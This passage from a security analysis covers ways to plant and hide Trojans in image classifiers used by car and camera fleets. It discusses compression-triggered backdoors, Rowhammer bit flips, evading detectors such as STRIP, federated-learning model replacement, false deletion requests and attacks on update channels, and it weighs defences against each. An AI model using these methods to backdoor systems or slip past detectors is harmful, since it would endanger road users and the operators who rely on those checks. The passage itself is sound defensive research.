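The Trojan was also less selective than one would expect from the clean scores. A rider in blue caused the full failure in 24.6% of cases, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4%. Both rates are well above the clean model's 12.5% for the original rider, though the comparison is imperfect because the road users differ. A developer who tested many kinds of riders and bicycles might therefore notice a problem without knowing the trigger.

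The evidence comes from one open-source system and one type of trigger. The researchers inserted the rider into recorded video and examined the planned path, but no car drove along it.

### Waiting for compression

An attacker can also design a Trojan that does nothing until the operator compresses the model. Suppose the camera company stores each weight in eight bits. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, a paper on memory attacks, give the standard formula by which a device reconstructs a weight W from its bits b₀ to b₇:

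W = (−2⁷ · b₇ + Σ 2ⁱ · bᵢ) · Δ, with the sum running from i = 0 to 6

The part in brackets is a whole number from −128 to 127, and Δ is the distance between neighbouring values. Compression rounds each weight to the nearest available value, which moves it by at most Δ/2.

In a model that hasn't been tampered with, some weights round up and others round down, so most of the errors cancel out. If a neuron adds up 200 inputs, each equal to 1, and the rounding step Δ is 0.01, random rounding errors would typically shift the total by about 0.04. If an attacker chose the weights so that all 200 rounded up by almost half a step, the total would shift by almost 1, about 25 times as much.

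The attacker would train the model so that the rounding errors from compression add up when the trigger is present and largely cancel on ordinary images. The trigger would have no effect before compression, so a test of the uncompressed file would find no working Trojan. The calculation gives the maximum effect of rounding in this example. A real attack would probably achieve less, because the same weights also have to classify ordinary images correctly.

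An attacker can similarly exploit compression that removes small weights. The attacker hides a Trojan by using many small weights to cancel its effect. When the compression program deletes these weights as unimportant, the Trojan becomes active.

The publisher of the pretrained network is unlikely to succeed with this attack, because the camera company retrains the network before compressing it, and even a tiny change to a weight near a rounding boundary can make it round the other way. A contractor who delivers the final uncompressed model has a better chance, but must predict the company's compression settings. Someone who controls the compression tool does not need the rounding trick, because they can write a Trojan directly into the tool's output.

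A Trojan could also enter through the compiler, the program that turns the network into instructions for a particular chip. A malicious compiler could change the network's calculations without changing its weights. Wang and colleagues describe a method by Clements and Lao that inserts a Trojan by changing a network's operations. The method got past defences that looked for Trojans in the weights.

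The engineers should therefore test the compressed and compiled file they plan to ship, although tests with ordinary images would still not reveal the Trojan. Haque and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, in which the same inputs always produce an identical file. The company could then repeat the compression and compilation on a separate machine and compare the results. This would expose a tampered build server, but not a malicious tool that both machines downloaded from the same supplier.

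### Changing the weights on a running device

After release, an attacker can try to change the copy of the model in a device's memory. Costales, Mao and colleagues demonstrated this on Linux and Windows computers in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Their attacker could already run programs on the victim's machine, with administrator rights if necessary, and knew the model's design and weights. They suggested that an attacker could get the weights by taking the software from one copy of the product. Many cameras in a fleet run the same model, so buying one could give an attacker the weights used in the others.

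A large change to the weights would require sending a lot of data to the device, which monitoring software might detect. To keep the change small, the researchers measured which weights most influenced the desired behaviour and retrained only those.

| Model | Total weights | Weights changed | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 2.1 million | About 100 | 98.1%, 98.6% | 33.2%, 99.7% |
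| CIFAR-10 images | 45.9 million | 1,000 | 95.0%, 91.0% | 9.9%, 90.8% |

The steering result is imprecise because the researchers counted any angle within 30 degrees of the correct one as accurate. The attacker's target was a right turn of about 46 degrees, so any angle from roughly 16 to 76 degrees counted as a success. This is why the original model's angles already met the attacker's goal a third of the time. The trigger was a small pattern added digitally to a corner of recorded images, and the researchers did not run the attack on a vehicle.

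An attacker with this much control could also interfere with the steering directly. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, did so on small research cars that travelled at 1 to 2 metres per second. They assumed the attacker had already broken into the car's software. They replaced the steering messages between the model and the motor controller, which caused large, steady deviations and added almost no computing time.

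A Trojan would mainly help the attacker hide. It can stay inactive until a particular sight appears on the road, and the attacker's program can stop running once it has changed the weights. Costales and colleagues add that changing a few weights is less likely to crash the system than injecting new code, and that investigators might never work out what the changed weights do.

This advantage lasts only until the device reloads the model from storage. If a car reloads its model at every start, the attacker's program has to stay on the car to repeat the change, and the carmaker could find it there. A security camera that runs for months without restarting would suit the attacker better.

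Someone with physical access to a device could rewrite its stored model. If the device checks the model's signature at startup, the attacker must also defeat that check. An attacker could also tamper with the camera. Wang and colleagues describe an "optical Trojan" that uses a modified lens to make a small trigger visible to the network. Both attacks require a visit to each device.

### Flipping bits in memory

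An attacker without permission to write to a model's weights can still change them by causing memory faults, usually with a method called Rowhammer. Common memory chips store bits as tiny electrical charges in closely packed rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row repeatedly, which can drain charge from a neighbouring row until some of its bits flip. The program does not need administrator rights, but it must run on the machine that holds the model.

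*TBT* (2019) claimed to be the first method for planting a Trojan in a deployed model by flipping bits in memory. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021), Tol, Islam and colleagues pointed out that much of the earlier research had only simulated the bit flips in software, and they reported the first complete attack on real hardware.

Early methods needed about ten to a hundred flips in exactly the right places. Li and colleagues reduced this to one with an attack called OneFlip. It works on models that store each weight as a 32-bit number of the form

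v = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa)

The exponent sets a power of two, so flipping one of its bits can change the weight greatly. In an example from the paper, a flip doubles a weight from 0.75 to 1.5. A specially designed trigger then raises the weight's input from 0.1 to 10, so the weight's contribution to the attacker's chosen answer goes from 0.075 to 15.

Across four image datasets, including one of German traffic signs, OneFlip had an average attack success rate of 99.6% and reduced clean accuracy by an average of 0.06%. The traffic-sign test used a dataset rather than a vehicle. A news article on CISO2CISO, a security website, says the researchers demonstrated the attack on DDR3 server memory, an older type.

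OneFlip is also poorly suited to the camera fleet because it targets 32-bit weights, while the cameras' compressed models store weights as small whole numbers. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* introduced SOLEFLIP, which its authors call the first one-bit attack on such models.

Flipping only the one bit that OneFlip targets is difficult, because hammering also flips others nearby. Roy and colleagues tested OneFlip on a desktop computer with three newer DDR4 memory modules from different manufacturers. It worked well on the module with the fewest weak spots. On the other two, its success rates were 83.2% and 66.7%, and clean accuracy fell from about 90% to 77.7% and 64.2%. Roy and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used the same hammering procedure for both. A gentler procedure might have caused fewer unwanted flips, but the remaining flips would have been less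 predictable.

The ROBBIN attack starts with a map of the bits that flip in a particular memory module. It then arranges the model in memory so that all the expected flips, including the unwanted ones, help create the Trojan. Success rates were close to 90% on all three memory modules tested, for both 32-bit and 8-bit versions of a small network. Clean accuracy fell by about five percentage points.

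Much of that success came from the trigger alone, a specially designed patch that covered about a tenth of the image. On one module, the researchers also tested the patch without any useful memory faults. It produced the attacker's answer 62% of the time on the 8-bit model and 49% on the 32-bit model, compared with 95% and 90% with the faults. The memory attack therefore added 33 and 41 percentage points, and the rest was an evasion attack that would have worked on an intact model.

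ROBBIN would be difficult to use against a whole fleet. Memory modules have different weak spots, even when they come from the same manufacturer, so the attacker would have to map the weak spots in each car or camera separately. The paper assumes a shared cloud or edge computer (a small server near the devices) where the attacker and the victim both run programs. Cars and cameras do not normally run strangers' programs, so the attacker would first have to break in. If a camera company classified images on a rented server, an attacker who rented space on the same machine might affect many cameras with one map.

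The earlier attacks involved programs running on an ordinary processor, but cars and cameras often have a processor and graphics unit that share memory. *BridgeHammer* (2026) extends the research to shared memory, which is closer to the hardware in these devices. Li and colleagues note that memory with error correction makes Rowhammer harder, but that most consumer machines do not have it.

Li and colleagues say that attacking a running model is more practical than attacking its training, since outsiders can rarely get into a company's training systems. This is plausible for a shared server, but for a car, a supplier who already provides part of the model seems to have an easier task than someone attacking the running model, and the supplier's Trojan would reach the whole fleet. The two routes can also overlap. If an attacker flips a bit near the end of training, the company may save the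 Trojan in its master copy and install it on every device.

A device can defend itself by avoiding the weak parts of its memory. Roy and colleagues found that this removed the attack's gain from the memory faults and restored clean accuracy to 91%. The share of memory a device must avoid varies widely, since the weak parts made up 7.1% of one module but 60.9% of another. A device could also compare the weights in memory with the signed file at regular intervals. That would help against an attacker without administrator rights, but one with full control could disable the check.

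### What scanning a model can establish

The carmaker can scan a pretrained network for Trojans before using it, including any that the publisher inserted, which comparing the file's hash with the publisher's would not detect. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for an unusually small pattern that would make the model assign images from other classes to one particular class. If it finds one, the carmaker can add the pattern to new images and check whether the model assigns them to that class.

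A scan that finds nothing is evidence only against the kinds of triggers that the tool can search for. A tool that looks for small patches, for example, may miss a trigger that consists of a rider staying in view for several frames. The result also applies only to the version of the model that the carmaker scanned, so a scan done before compression may miss a Trojan that compression activates.

A scan can also come too late. Roy and colleagues point out that the flipped bits exist only in memory, so an investigator who reloads the model from storage gets a clean copy. They say such attacks leave no forensic traces. This is true of the stored model, but the attacker's program may still leave traces elsewhere on the machine. They did not test whether live monitoring would catch ROBBIN, so that remains an open question.

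Some defences check each image while the model is in use. STRIP mixes an incoming image with several others and measures how uncertain the model's answers are, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i. Mixing ordinary images usually makes the model less certain. If a trigger is present, the model may keep giving the attacker's answer with great confidence, and the low entropy reveals it.

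Costales and colleagues showed how an attacker could avoid STRIP's entropy check. They trained a Trojan on handwritten digits so that triggered images produced the same range of entropy as clean ones. This lowered clean accuracy from 99.1% to 97.4% and the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 95.2%, but STRIP could no longer tell triggered images from clean ones. More recently, Li and colleagues reported that OneFlip also withstood defences against Trojans. A detector that catches most known Trojans may therefore still miss one built by an attacker who has studied the detector.

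Even a good scanner would produce mostly false alarms if Trojans were rare. Suppose that one pretrained network in 1,000 contains a Trojan, and that a scanner catches 90% of Trojaned networks but also flags 5% of clean ones. Among 1,000 networks, it would flag about 51, of which on average fewer than one would contain a Trojan. A network that passed would have roughly a one in 9,500 chance of containing one. These rates are invented, and the real share of Trojaned networks is unknown. A pass would be less reassuring if an attacker had designed the Trojan to avoid the scanner.

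### Access, reach and traces

The table compares the positions for the two invented fleets. "Reach" assumes the attack works and the operator does not find it before release.

| Attacker's position | Access needed | Reach | Traces left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a pretrained network | Control of the published weights, which must keep the Trojan through retraining | Potentially both fleets, and others that use the network | Trojan in the published file and perhaps a weaker one in the shipped model |
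| Training contractor | Control of training or of the delivered model | Every device that runs the model | Trojan in the delivered file, possibly inactive until compression |
| Insider | Permission to replace a model before signing | Every device that runs the model | Altered file and possibly access records |
| Supplier of a compression or compilation tool | Control of the tool | Every model that the tool processes | Altered output, which a different trusted tool might reveal |
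| Program on the device | Administrator rights and knowledge of the weights | One device, or more if the same break-in works across the fleet | Changed weights until reload, and traces of the break-in |
| Person with the device in hand | Ability to rewrite storage and defeat the signature check | One device per visit | Altered file and perhaps physical damage |
| Program that causes memory faults | Code on the same machine, knowledge of the weights and, for ROBBIN, a map of weak memory | One device per map, or many cameras through a shared server | Flipped bits until reload, and possibly traces of the program |

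## False contributions and false error reports from devices

An attacker who breaks into one car can change the model in that car. The attacker can also reach the rest of the fleet through what the car sends back, because the carmaker trains on material from its fleet. The car might send a false change to the model, a false error report or a request to delete data. Each is a fake request for the carmaker to update the model. If the carmaker acts on it, its own engineers make the harmful change, sign it and send it to every car, so the attacker doesn't have to forge an install instruction.

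### Averaging and model replacement

In each round of federated learning, the server draws a random selection of devices and combines the changes to the weights that they send back. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, give the usual rule for combining these changes. If every device has equal weight, the rule is

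θ_new = θ + (η/n) · Σ d_u

where θ is the current model, n the number of devices drawn, d_u the change that device u sends, and η the size of the server's step. When η is 1, the new model is the plain average of the devices' models.

One device out of n normally has little influence on an average. An attacker who wants the server to end up with a particular model X can overcome this by sending a greatly enlarged change:

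d_a = (n/η) · (X − θ)

The server multiplies this by η/n, which cancels the enlargement, and the result is

θ_new = X + (η/n) · (the sum of the other devices' changes)

Late in training the honest changes are small, so the new model is almost exactly X. Suppose that 1,000 cars take part, η is 1, and the attacker wants to raise one weight from 0.50 to 0.80. Sending a change of 0.30 would raise the weight by only 0.0003 after averaging, but sending 300 would raise it by the full 0.30. An attacker who knew the other contributions could cancel them exactly. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic, but note that the attacker can estimate the contributions from the previous round.

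A limit on the size of contributions stops this simple version. If the server caps each change to the weight above at 0.01, the attacker can move the average by only 0.00001 per round. Moving it by 0.30 would take 30,000 contributions, even if no honest car pushed it back. The server has to enforce the limit itself, since a compromised car can ignore a rule in its own software.

The limit also fails if devices can choose their own weight in the average. *SecFedDrive*, by Kumar, Ebbrecht and colleagues, uses a common version of the formula that gives more weight to devices with more training data. If 999 honest cars each hold 1,000 images and the attacker's car falsely reports a million, the attacker gets about half of the total weight. Equal weights prevent this but ignore real differences in how much data each car has.

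Privacy measures can interfere with all these checks. A car's contribution can reveal something about the images it trained on, so some systems combine contributions in a form that hides each one from the server. The server then cannot easily measure the size of a single contribution or detect an unusual one. In 2020, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues described achieving both security and privacy as an open problem.

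### A hundred cars in a hundred thousand

Suppose that the carmaker uses federated learning and the attacker controls 100 of its 100,000 cars, or 0.1%. The server draws 1,000 cars per round. The chance that it draws at least one of the attacker's is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

After ten rounds, the chance that at least one of the attacker's cars has taken part is above 99.99%, but taking part gives the attacker little power to change the model. On average, the attacker has one car in a round of 1,000, and a size limit keeps that car's influence to about a thousandth of the total. Even if the server drew all 100 of the attacker's cars at once, they would make up only 10% of the round.

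The attacker also cannot choose which training round to attack, and later rounds of honest training may undo the damage. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues expect the distortion from an attack that replaces the whole model to last only a few rounds, possibly one. A Trojan might survive later training, but it would still have to get past the carmaker's tests before release.

Published experiments usually give the attacker a much larger share. Kumar and colleagues simulated ten participants who jointly trained a model to predict steering angles from camera images. The Trojan's attack success rate was 93.58% with one attacker and 99.73% with five. The model's error on ordinary driving hardly changed. One participant in ten corresponds to 10,000 of the invented carmaker's cars.

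Their defence reduced the attack's success rate to about 2%. Part of it compares each image with the previous frame before training and rejects unusual differences. This check could help if someone has altered only a car's stored images, but an attacker who controls the car's software could switch it off.

### Waterlogged roads labelled as dry

The most detailed test on vehicle images is in *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026), which simulated 100 vehicles training classifiers for road-surface friction, material and unevenness on photographs from vehicle-mounted cameras. Thirty of the vehicles were malicious, and the server selected 20 of the 100 in each of 60 rounds. The malicious vehicles did not alter their images but changed labels from a more hazardous class to a safer one, such as from "water" to "dry", then trained normally and sent the result to the server.

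An attack like this does not need enlarged contributions, so a size limit alone will not stop it. The server also never receives the false labels, because the images and labels stay in the vehicles.

Across six networks and three tasks, the models correctly classified an average of 76.34% of hazardous images before the attack. The attack lowered that share by 42.95 percentage points and raised the share assigned to the attacker's safer class by 35.69 points. Overall accuracy fell by only 9.57 points.

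Several defences use robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average with a rule that gives less influence to unusual contributions. Trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging. Krum selects the single contribution closest to the others. The table shows how some of these rules performed on the friction task with one of the six networks, EfficientNet-B1.

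| Training | "Water" images classified correctly | "Water" images classified as "dry" | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain average | 75.7% | 3.4% | 86.1% |
| Attack, plain average | 38.1% | 33.0% | 80.5% |
| Attack, trimmed mean | 46.5% | 27.0% | 81.5% |
| Attack, Krum | 4.9% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| Attack, DEFEND | 80.4% | 5.4% | 84.4% |
| Attack, FedTrident | 84.4% | 3.9% | 84.8% |

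Krum, which selects the contribution closest to the others, did worse than no defence. This is probably because honest cars drive on different roads and send very different changes, while the attackers all push the model in the same direction. The contribution Krum selects may then come from an attacker.

FedTrident uses this similarity. It compares the vehicles' changes to the weights that lead to each of the model's possible answers, and finds the two answers for which those changes are largest and differ most in direction. It treats these as the class under attack and the class the attacker wants. It then sorts the contributions into two groups using only the weights for those two answers, and discards the more tightly packed group. If the server has labelled images to test on, it can also reject a new model that has become much worse on the suspected class.

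Each vehicle has a rating, which starts at 0.80 and rises by 0.05 whenever its contribution looks honest. The first bad verdict lowers the rating by 0.15, a second in a row by 0.30 and a third by 0.45, so three in a row exclude a new vehicle. The server then subtracts the excluded vehicle's average past contribution from the model.

With this defence, the model classified 81.14% of hazardous images correctly on average and assigned 3.44% to the attacker's class. Surprisingly, both figures are slightly better than without an attack. FedTrident may protect the suspected class in particular, since overall accuracy was about one point lower than without an attack. The defence also worked when the attackers first changed "water" to "wet" for ten rounds and then to "dry".

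Liu and Papadimitratos tested malicious shares from 0% to 40%, and the lowest share above zero was 10%. The invented attacker's share is only 0.1%, and at that level parts of the defence might not work as described. FedTrident always sorts the contributions into two groups and discards one. About 37% of the invented carmaker's rounds would have no attacker, and most of the others would have only one or two, too few to form a group. The server would then discard honest contributions. In the tests without attackers, the model stayed reliable on the attacked class, but Liu and Papadimitratos did not measure how many honest vehicles the server wrongly excluded.

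Ratings would also build up slowly in a large fleet. In the simulation, each vehicle would take part 12 times on average in 60 rounds. If the carmaker draws 1,000 cars each round from a fleet of 100,000, only about 2% of the fleet would take part three or more times in that period, and few attackers could therefore collect three bad verdicts.

The attack has no trigger, so a carmaker that tests each class separately on trustworthy labelled images should notice the problem before release. Liu and Papadimitratos leave tests with real vehicles and networks to future work.

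### What share an attacker could hold

To match the 30% in the road-surface study, an attacker would need to control 30,000 of the invented carmaker's cars. Breaking into them one at a time would be impractical. A flaw that gave remote access to all of them would be enough, but an attacker with that much control could tamper with those cars directly. Poisoning the shared model would mainly appeal to an attacker who wanted to reach the remaining 70,000 cars or hide the source of the fault.

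Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued more broadly that research assumes too many compromised devices. They found federated learning highly robust under conditions closer to those of deployed systems, even with simple, lightweight defences. They mainly studied attacks that reduce overall accuracy, so their result is weaker evidence of robustness against a Trojan or an error in one class, which needs a smaller change to the model.

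An attacker who can register devices that do not exist could control a large share of the registered devices without buying any cars or cameras. Liu and Papadimitratos assume that each vehicle has a certificate from a central authority, but they allow for attackers who have registered with valid credentials. Registering thousands of false cars should be hard if the carmaker installs a secret key in each real car at the factory. The camera company is more exposed if it accepts any device with a plausible serial number. Even real cameras may be affordable in small numbers. At $30 each, 0.1% of the camera fleet would cost $30,000, although 30% would cost $9 million.

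All this matters only if the fleet uses federated learning, and there is little public evidence that vehicle or camera fleets train their classifiers this way. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues list phone keyboards, speech recognition and video recommendations among the established uses of federated learning. For road surfaces, Liu and Papadimitratos cite several research systems that explore whether the approach is feasible, but no carmaker's fleet. For now, false contributions seem to be more a risk to consider when designing a fleet than a problem in current ones.

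### Repairing a model from one report

A fleet can accept error reports without using federated learning. The operator usually responds to a report by collecting more images and retraining the model. Researchers have also developed a more direct method that changes the model in response to a single report.

*Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024) is a method designed to remove Trojans from large pretrained networks. In its setting, a provider runs a network that turns each image into a feature vector, which is a list of numbers, and customers build their own classifiers on these vectors. A customer who finds a misclassified image sends it to the provider, along with a reference image of the same class that the customer's classifier got right.

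The provider does not have the customer's classifier, so it works only with the vectors. If the reported image contains a trigger, the trigger probably causes the difference between the image's vector and the reference's vector. The provider covers one part of the image at a time and measures how much the difference changes. It treats the parts that affect the difference most as the trigger.

It then adjusts the network to make the following loss as small as possible:

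L = −sim(h′(b), h′(r)) − λ₁ · mean of sim(h(x), h′(x)) − λ₂ · mean of sim(h′(x ⊕ t), h′(x))

Here h is the old network and h′ the new one, b is the misclassified image, r the reference and t the suspected trigger. sim measures the similarity of two vectors, and x ⊕ t is an image x with the trigger pasted onto it. The averages cover the reference and a collection of clean images, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the averages. The first term trains the new network to represent the two reported images similarly. The second keeps its response to clean images unchanged, and the third trains it to ignore the trigger on any image.

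In the main experiment, one report reduced the attack success rate from 99.82% to 2.39%. Clean accuracy was 76.46% before the repair and 76.59% after it. All three terms were necessary. Clean accuracy dropped to 48.50% without the second term, and the attack still succeeded 26.49% of the time without the third term.

The method works less well on some triggers. When the trigger appeared at random positions, the attack still succeeded 41.43% of the time against the basic version of the method, but only 3.50% against a modified version. With a faint pattern across the whole image as the trigger, the attack succeeded 59.82% of the time because the provider could not identify the trigger. If a Trojan has several triggers, the provider needs a report for each.

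### What a false report could do

Mudjacking relies on the customer's claim that the two images belong to the same class. Liu and colleagues assume that the customer is honest. They acknowledge that a malicious customer could send carefully designed reports, but leave it to future research to determine whether this would work.

This might happen through the loss. Suppose that a false customer sends images of a stop sign and a speed-limit sign and claims that they are the same type. The first term would pull their vectors together. The search for a trigger might pick out the lettering that distinguishes the signs, and the third term would then train the network to ignore that lettering. The second term would counteract this if the provider's clean images include enough road signs. Nobody has measured which effect would be stronger, and the attack has not been demonstrated, but the possibility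 is a reason for caution.

A person at the provider could look at the two images and reject the report, but this is harder if the customer wants to keep the reference image private. Liu and colleagues found that the repair worked almost as well when the customer sent only the reference's feature vector and the provider generated an artificial image to match it. This protects the customer's data, but the provider can no longer see whether the reference is a stop sign.

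False reports could also do damage if there were many of them. Even with genuine reports of a Trojan, clean accuracy fell from 76.46% to 74.88% after three repairs in a row, and three repairs are weak evidence of what would happen after a hundred. A provider should therefore test the network after every repair and be able to return to an earlier version. If a harmful repair were made to the pretrained network behind both invented fleets, the damage could spread to the cars and the cameras once the two companies adopted the new version.

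An operator that only collects reports for retraining is safer, because a labeller sees each image before it enters the training set. If a car reports that a stop sign is a speed-limit sign, the labeller can correct the label. Reports can still help an attacker get images into the training set. If the 100 compromised cars each send one report a day for a month and the carmaker keeps them all, the attacker contributes 3,000 images. That is 0.3% of a training set of one million, and ten times as many as the five altered junctions would supply.

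Those images also need not show a real scene. Someone who controls the car, unlike an outsider at the roadside, can edit individual pixels before sending the image, which makes correct-label attacks like that of Shafahi and colleagues relevant. The attacker would still have to design the images for a model that the carmaker keeps changing.

### Requests to delete data

Deleting training data can change a model as much as adding it can. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people ask companies to erase their personal data. A company may then retrain its model without that data or use machine unlearning, a faster way to remove the data's influence.

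*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) showed how an attacker can exploit data deletion requests. The attacker adds correctly labelled poison images to the training data, along with a second set of images that cancels their effect, so the first model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the company to delete the second set. After the deletion, the poison takes effect and the model misclassifies an image that the attacker chose in advance.

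The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 and on two small collections of larger photographs. The threat to the invented carmaker is limited because the attack targets one particular image, whereas a moving car sees a sign in many frames from different angles. The carmaker may also have added thousands of new images by the time it retrains, which could weaken the effect. The carmaker could delete everything that came from the same person, but an attacker with two accounts could submit the poison from one and the cancelling images from the other. The safest course is to test the model in full after a deletion, as if it were new.

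FedTrident's repair step has a related problem, because it also deletes an excluded car's past contributions by subtracting them. If the server wrongly excludes a group of honest cars that all drive on snowy roads, it removes some of what the model learned about snow. An attacker might try to provoke such a mistake, though Liu and Papadimitratos did not test this.

### Checking the sender and the claim

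The carmaker can require every car to sign its messages with a secret key, preferably one stored in a chip that does not release it. This makes it difficult to send reports from cars that don't exist, and the carmaker can block a key that is used to send false reports. The signature shows which car sent a report, but an attacker who controls that car's software can still get false reports signed.

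Privacy protections also make vehicles harder to identify. Liu and Papadimitratos use certificates that last from minutes to hours, to make vehicles hard to track over time. The server can link a vehicle's contributions within a training run, but not between runs. A vehicle that it excludes from one run could therefore join the next under a new certificate, unless the certificate authority identifies it and withdraws its credentials. The authority also has to prevent a vehicle from using several certificates at once to pose as several vehicles.

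Rate limits restrict how much each device can send. If the carmaker accepted one report per car per week instead of one per day, the 100 compromised cars would supply about 430 images a month instead of 3,000. The limit does little against someone who can register unlimited false devices, so it depends on reliable device identities. It also discards genuine reports, since a car that passes through badly marked roadworks may have good reason to send ten in an afternoon.

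The carmaker can also compare a report with what other vehicles recorded. If 200 fleet cars pass a junction every day and only one reports that the stop sign has become a speed-limit sign, the report is suspect. This check is stronger if people examine the other cars' images, because all the cars run the same model and may make the same mistake. It cannot detect an attacker who alters the real scene, since every passing camera records the alteration. Only one car may record an event that lasts a few seconds, and a security camera inside a shop may be the only one covering its area.

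A carmaker that checks error reports against other cars could dismiss a genuine report of a Trojan. If someone puts a trigger sticker on a sign for an hour, and only one car passes and reports the error in that time, its report will conflict with what hundreds of cars saw before and after. The carmaker would have to look at the image from that car to find the sticker.

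## Fake update requests to devices and compromised update channels

An attacker can send a fake update request directly to a car or camera, instead of using false reports to get the operator to change the model. The device then installs software the operator never intended for it. The attacker needs no influence over training. They can prepare a Trojaned model on their own computer, reinstall an old model with a known fault, or leave the model alone and replace the program that acts on its outputs.

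### Four routes onto a device

In the simplest attack, the attacker sends the device a forged command to install a file, as if it came from the operator. This works on devices that do not check who sent a message. *CVE-2026-27509*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes such a flaw in the Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree. On several firmware versions, someone on a nearby network can send the robot a program without logging in. The robot stores the program and runs it with full rights when the user presses a certain button on the controller.

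Many devices request updates from a server instead of waiting for the server to send them. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as the Wi-Fi that a parked car uses, can intercept the request and send a false reply. The reply may link to a different file or state that no update is available.

A malicious instruction from a compromised server is harder to recognise than a fake request, because it comes from the right address and may carry a genuine signature. The attacker has broken into the operator's systems or has an account there, and uses the update channel as an employee would. Unless the operator releases updates to a few devices first, one instruction can reach the whole fleet.

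The attacker can also trick a person into installing a fake update. Version 2.1.0 of the Uptane Standard, a framework for secure vehicle updates, gives the example of a carmaker posting genuine update drives to owners and dealers to fix a faulty keyless entry device. An attacker could post fake USB drives in the same way, or send a camera's owner an urgent message with a file to install. The deceived person can do little harm if the device checks the file's signature. The trick works where an owner can skip the check, or where a technician writes software through the car's diagnostic port, a route Uptane does not cover.

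### Uptane's threat model

Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues presented the original design in *Uptane* in 2016. They adapted The Update Framework, which protects software collections such as the Python Package Index, for use in cars. A car contains many small computers from different suppliers, called electronic control units (ECUs), and some have too little computing power to do much checking. In Uptane, a more powerful unit called the Primary downloads and checks updates for the others, called Secondaries.

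The Standard lists four attacker goals, from least to most severe:

- reading updates, for example to compare two versions and find the weakness that the newer one fixes
- preventing updates from installing
- making one or more ECUs fail
- controlling ECUs, and possibly the car

An update that includes a classifier contains the model's weights. Someone who merely reads the update gains the knowledge that many evasion attacks and the memory attack OneFlip require, without having to take a car apart.

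The attacker can intercept and change messages, either between the car and the servers or on the car's internal network. They can also take over one of the two servers, along with any keys stored on it, and either the Primary or a Secondary in a car. The threat model excludes an attacker who controls both servers, or both a Primary and a Secondary in the same car.

One server, the Image repository, holds the update files and signed information about them, including each file's name, size and hash. People control it and rarely change it, so they can keep its most important signing keys offline. The other server, the Director repository, decides which car should install which file. It looks up the car's ECUs in a private database and signs instructions for that car on demand, so its keys have to be online.

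In simplified form, a unit that performs what Uptane calls full verification installs a file M only if

H(M) = h_D = h_I, c_new ≥ c_old and t < t_exp

Here H(M) is the hash that the unit computes from the file, and h_D and h_I are the hashes signed by the Director and the Image repository. The release counter c goes up with each new version, t is the current time, and t_exp is when the signed information expires. The Standard recommends the release counter but does not require it. The Primary must perform full verification. A Secondary should too, but one with limited computing power may check only the Director's information.

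### What each server and key gives an attacker

Each repository divides its signing among four roles. Root issues and revokes the keys of the other roles, and Timestamp shows whether anything is new. Snapshot records which versions of the signed information belong together, and Targets signs the hashes and sizes of the files. On the Image repository, the carmaker can let suppliers sign the files for the ECUs they make.

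The table combines the Standard's rules with the analysis by Kuppusamy and colleagues. It assumes that the unit performs full verification and uses release counters.

| What the attacker holds | What they can do | Effect on a sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Only the network | Block or delay updates, and read them if unencrypted | The car keeps its present model |
| The Director and its keys | Withhold updates, or order genuine files that do not work together | A genuine model runs with the wrong companion software |
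| The Image repository and its keys | Withhold files, or sign a malicious file that the unit rejects unless the Director also names it | Usually none beyond a missed update |
| The Director, plus the Image repository's Timestamp and Snapshot keys and one supplier's key | Install any software on the ECUs whose files that supplier signs | A Trojaned model, if the supplier signs the model |
| Both repositories and all their keys | Install any software on any ECU | Any model on every car |

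Compromising the Image repository could help an attacker more than the table suggests. The Standard lets the carmaker decide how the Director chooses files. If the Director automatically selected the newest file in the Image repository, an attacker with the right keys could add a malicious model and wait for the Director to tell vehicles to install it. The two signatures would be independent only if a person approved each new file on the Director's side.

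A Root key is especially valuable because its holder can replace the other keys on that repository. Kuppusamy and colleagues also point out that the holder can withhold updates indefinitely by repeatedly renewing old signatures.

A weak Secondary, which checks only the Director's information, will accept any software from an attacker who has the Director's keys and has taken over the car's Primary. Kuppusamy and colleagues therefore recommend full verification for every safety-critical ECU. The computer that reads road signs should handle this easily, since running a neural network takes far more computation than checking a few signatures.

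The benefit of two repositories depends on keeping them separate. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance per year of taking over the Director and a 1% chance of getting the Image repository's keys. If the two events were independent, the chance of both would be 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%. If one administrator's laptop gave access to both, the chance could be as high as 1%, which is 20 times as high.

### Old models, missing repairs and wrong combinations

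Some attacks on updates need no malicious file. In a rollback attack, the device installs a genuine but older version. Suppose version 12 of the sign model confuses two speed limits and version 13 corrects this. The carmaker signed both, so a device that checks only the signature will accept version 12 again. The release counter prevents this even if the attacker controls the Director, because the Image repository's information gives version 12 a lower counter than the version in the car.

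In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending a device old signed information so that it can't detect a newer version. An attacker who had planted a Trojan could use this to keep the old model in selected cars after the carmaker discovered the Trojan and released a repaired model. Uptane limits freeze attacks with expiry dates, but checking them requires the correct time. Kuppusamy and colleagues added a time server because ECUs often have no reliable clock.

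An expiry date reveals the freeze but doesn't repair the model. If the information expires after seven days, the car can detect the freeze within a week, but an attacker who controls its connection can also block the repair and any warning to the carmaker. The carmaker would notice only that the car had stopped connecting. If 2% of its 100,000 cars were offline in a given month for ordinary reasons, such as a long stay in a garage with no signal, this car would be one of about 2,000 offline cars.

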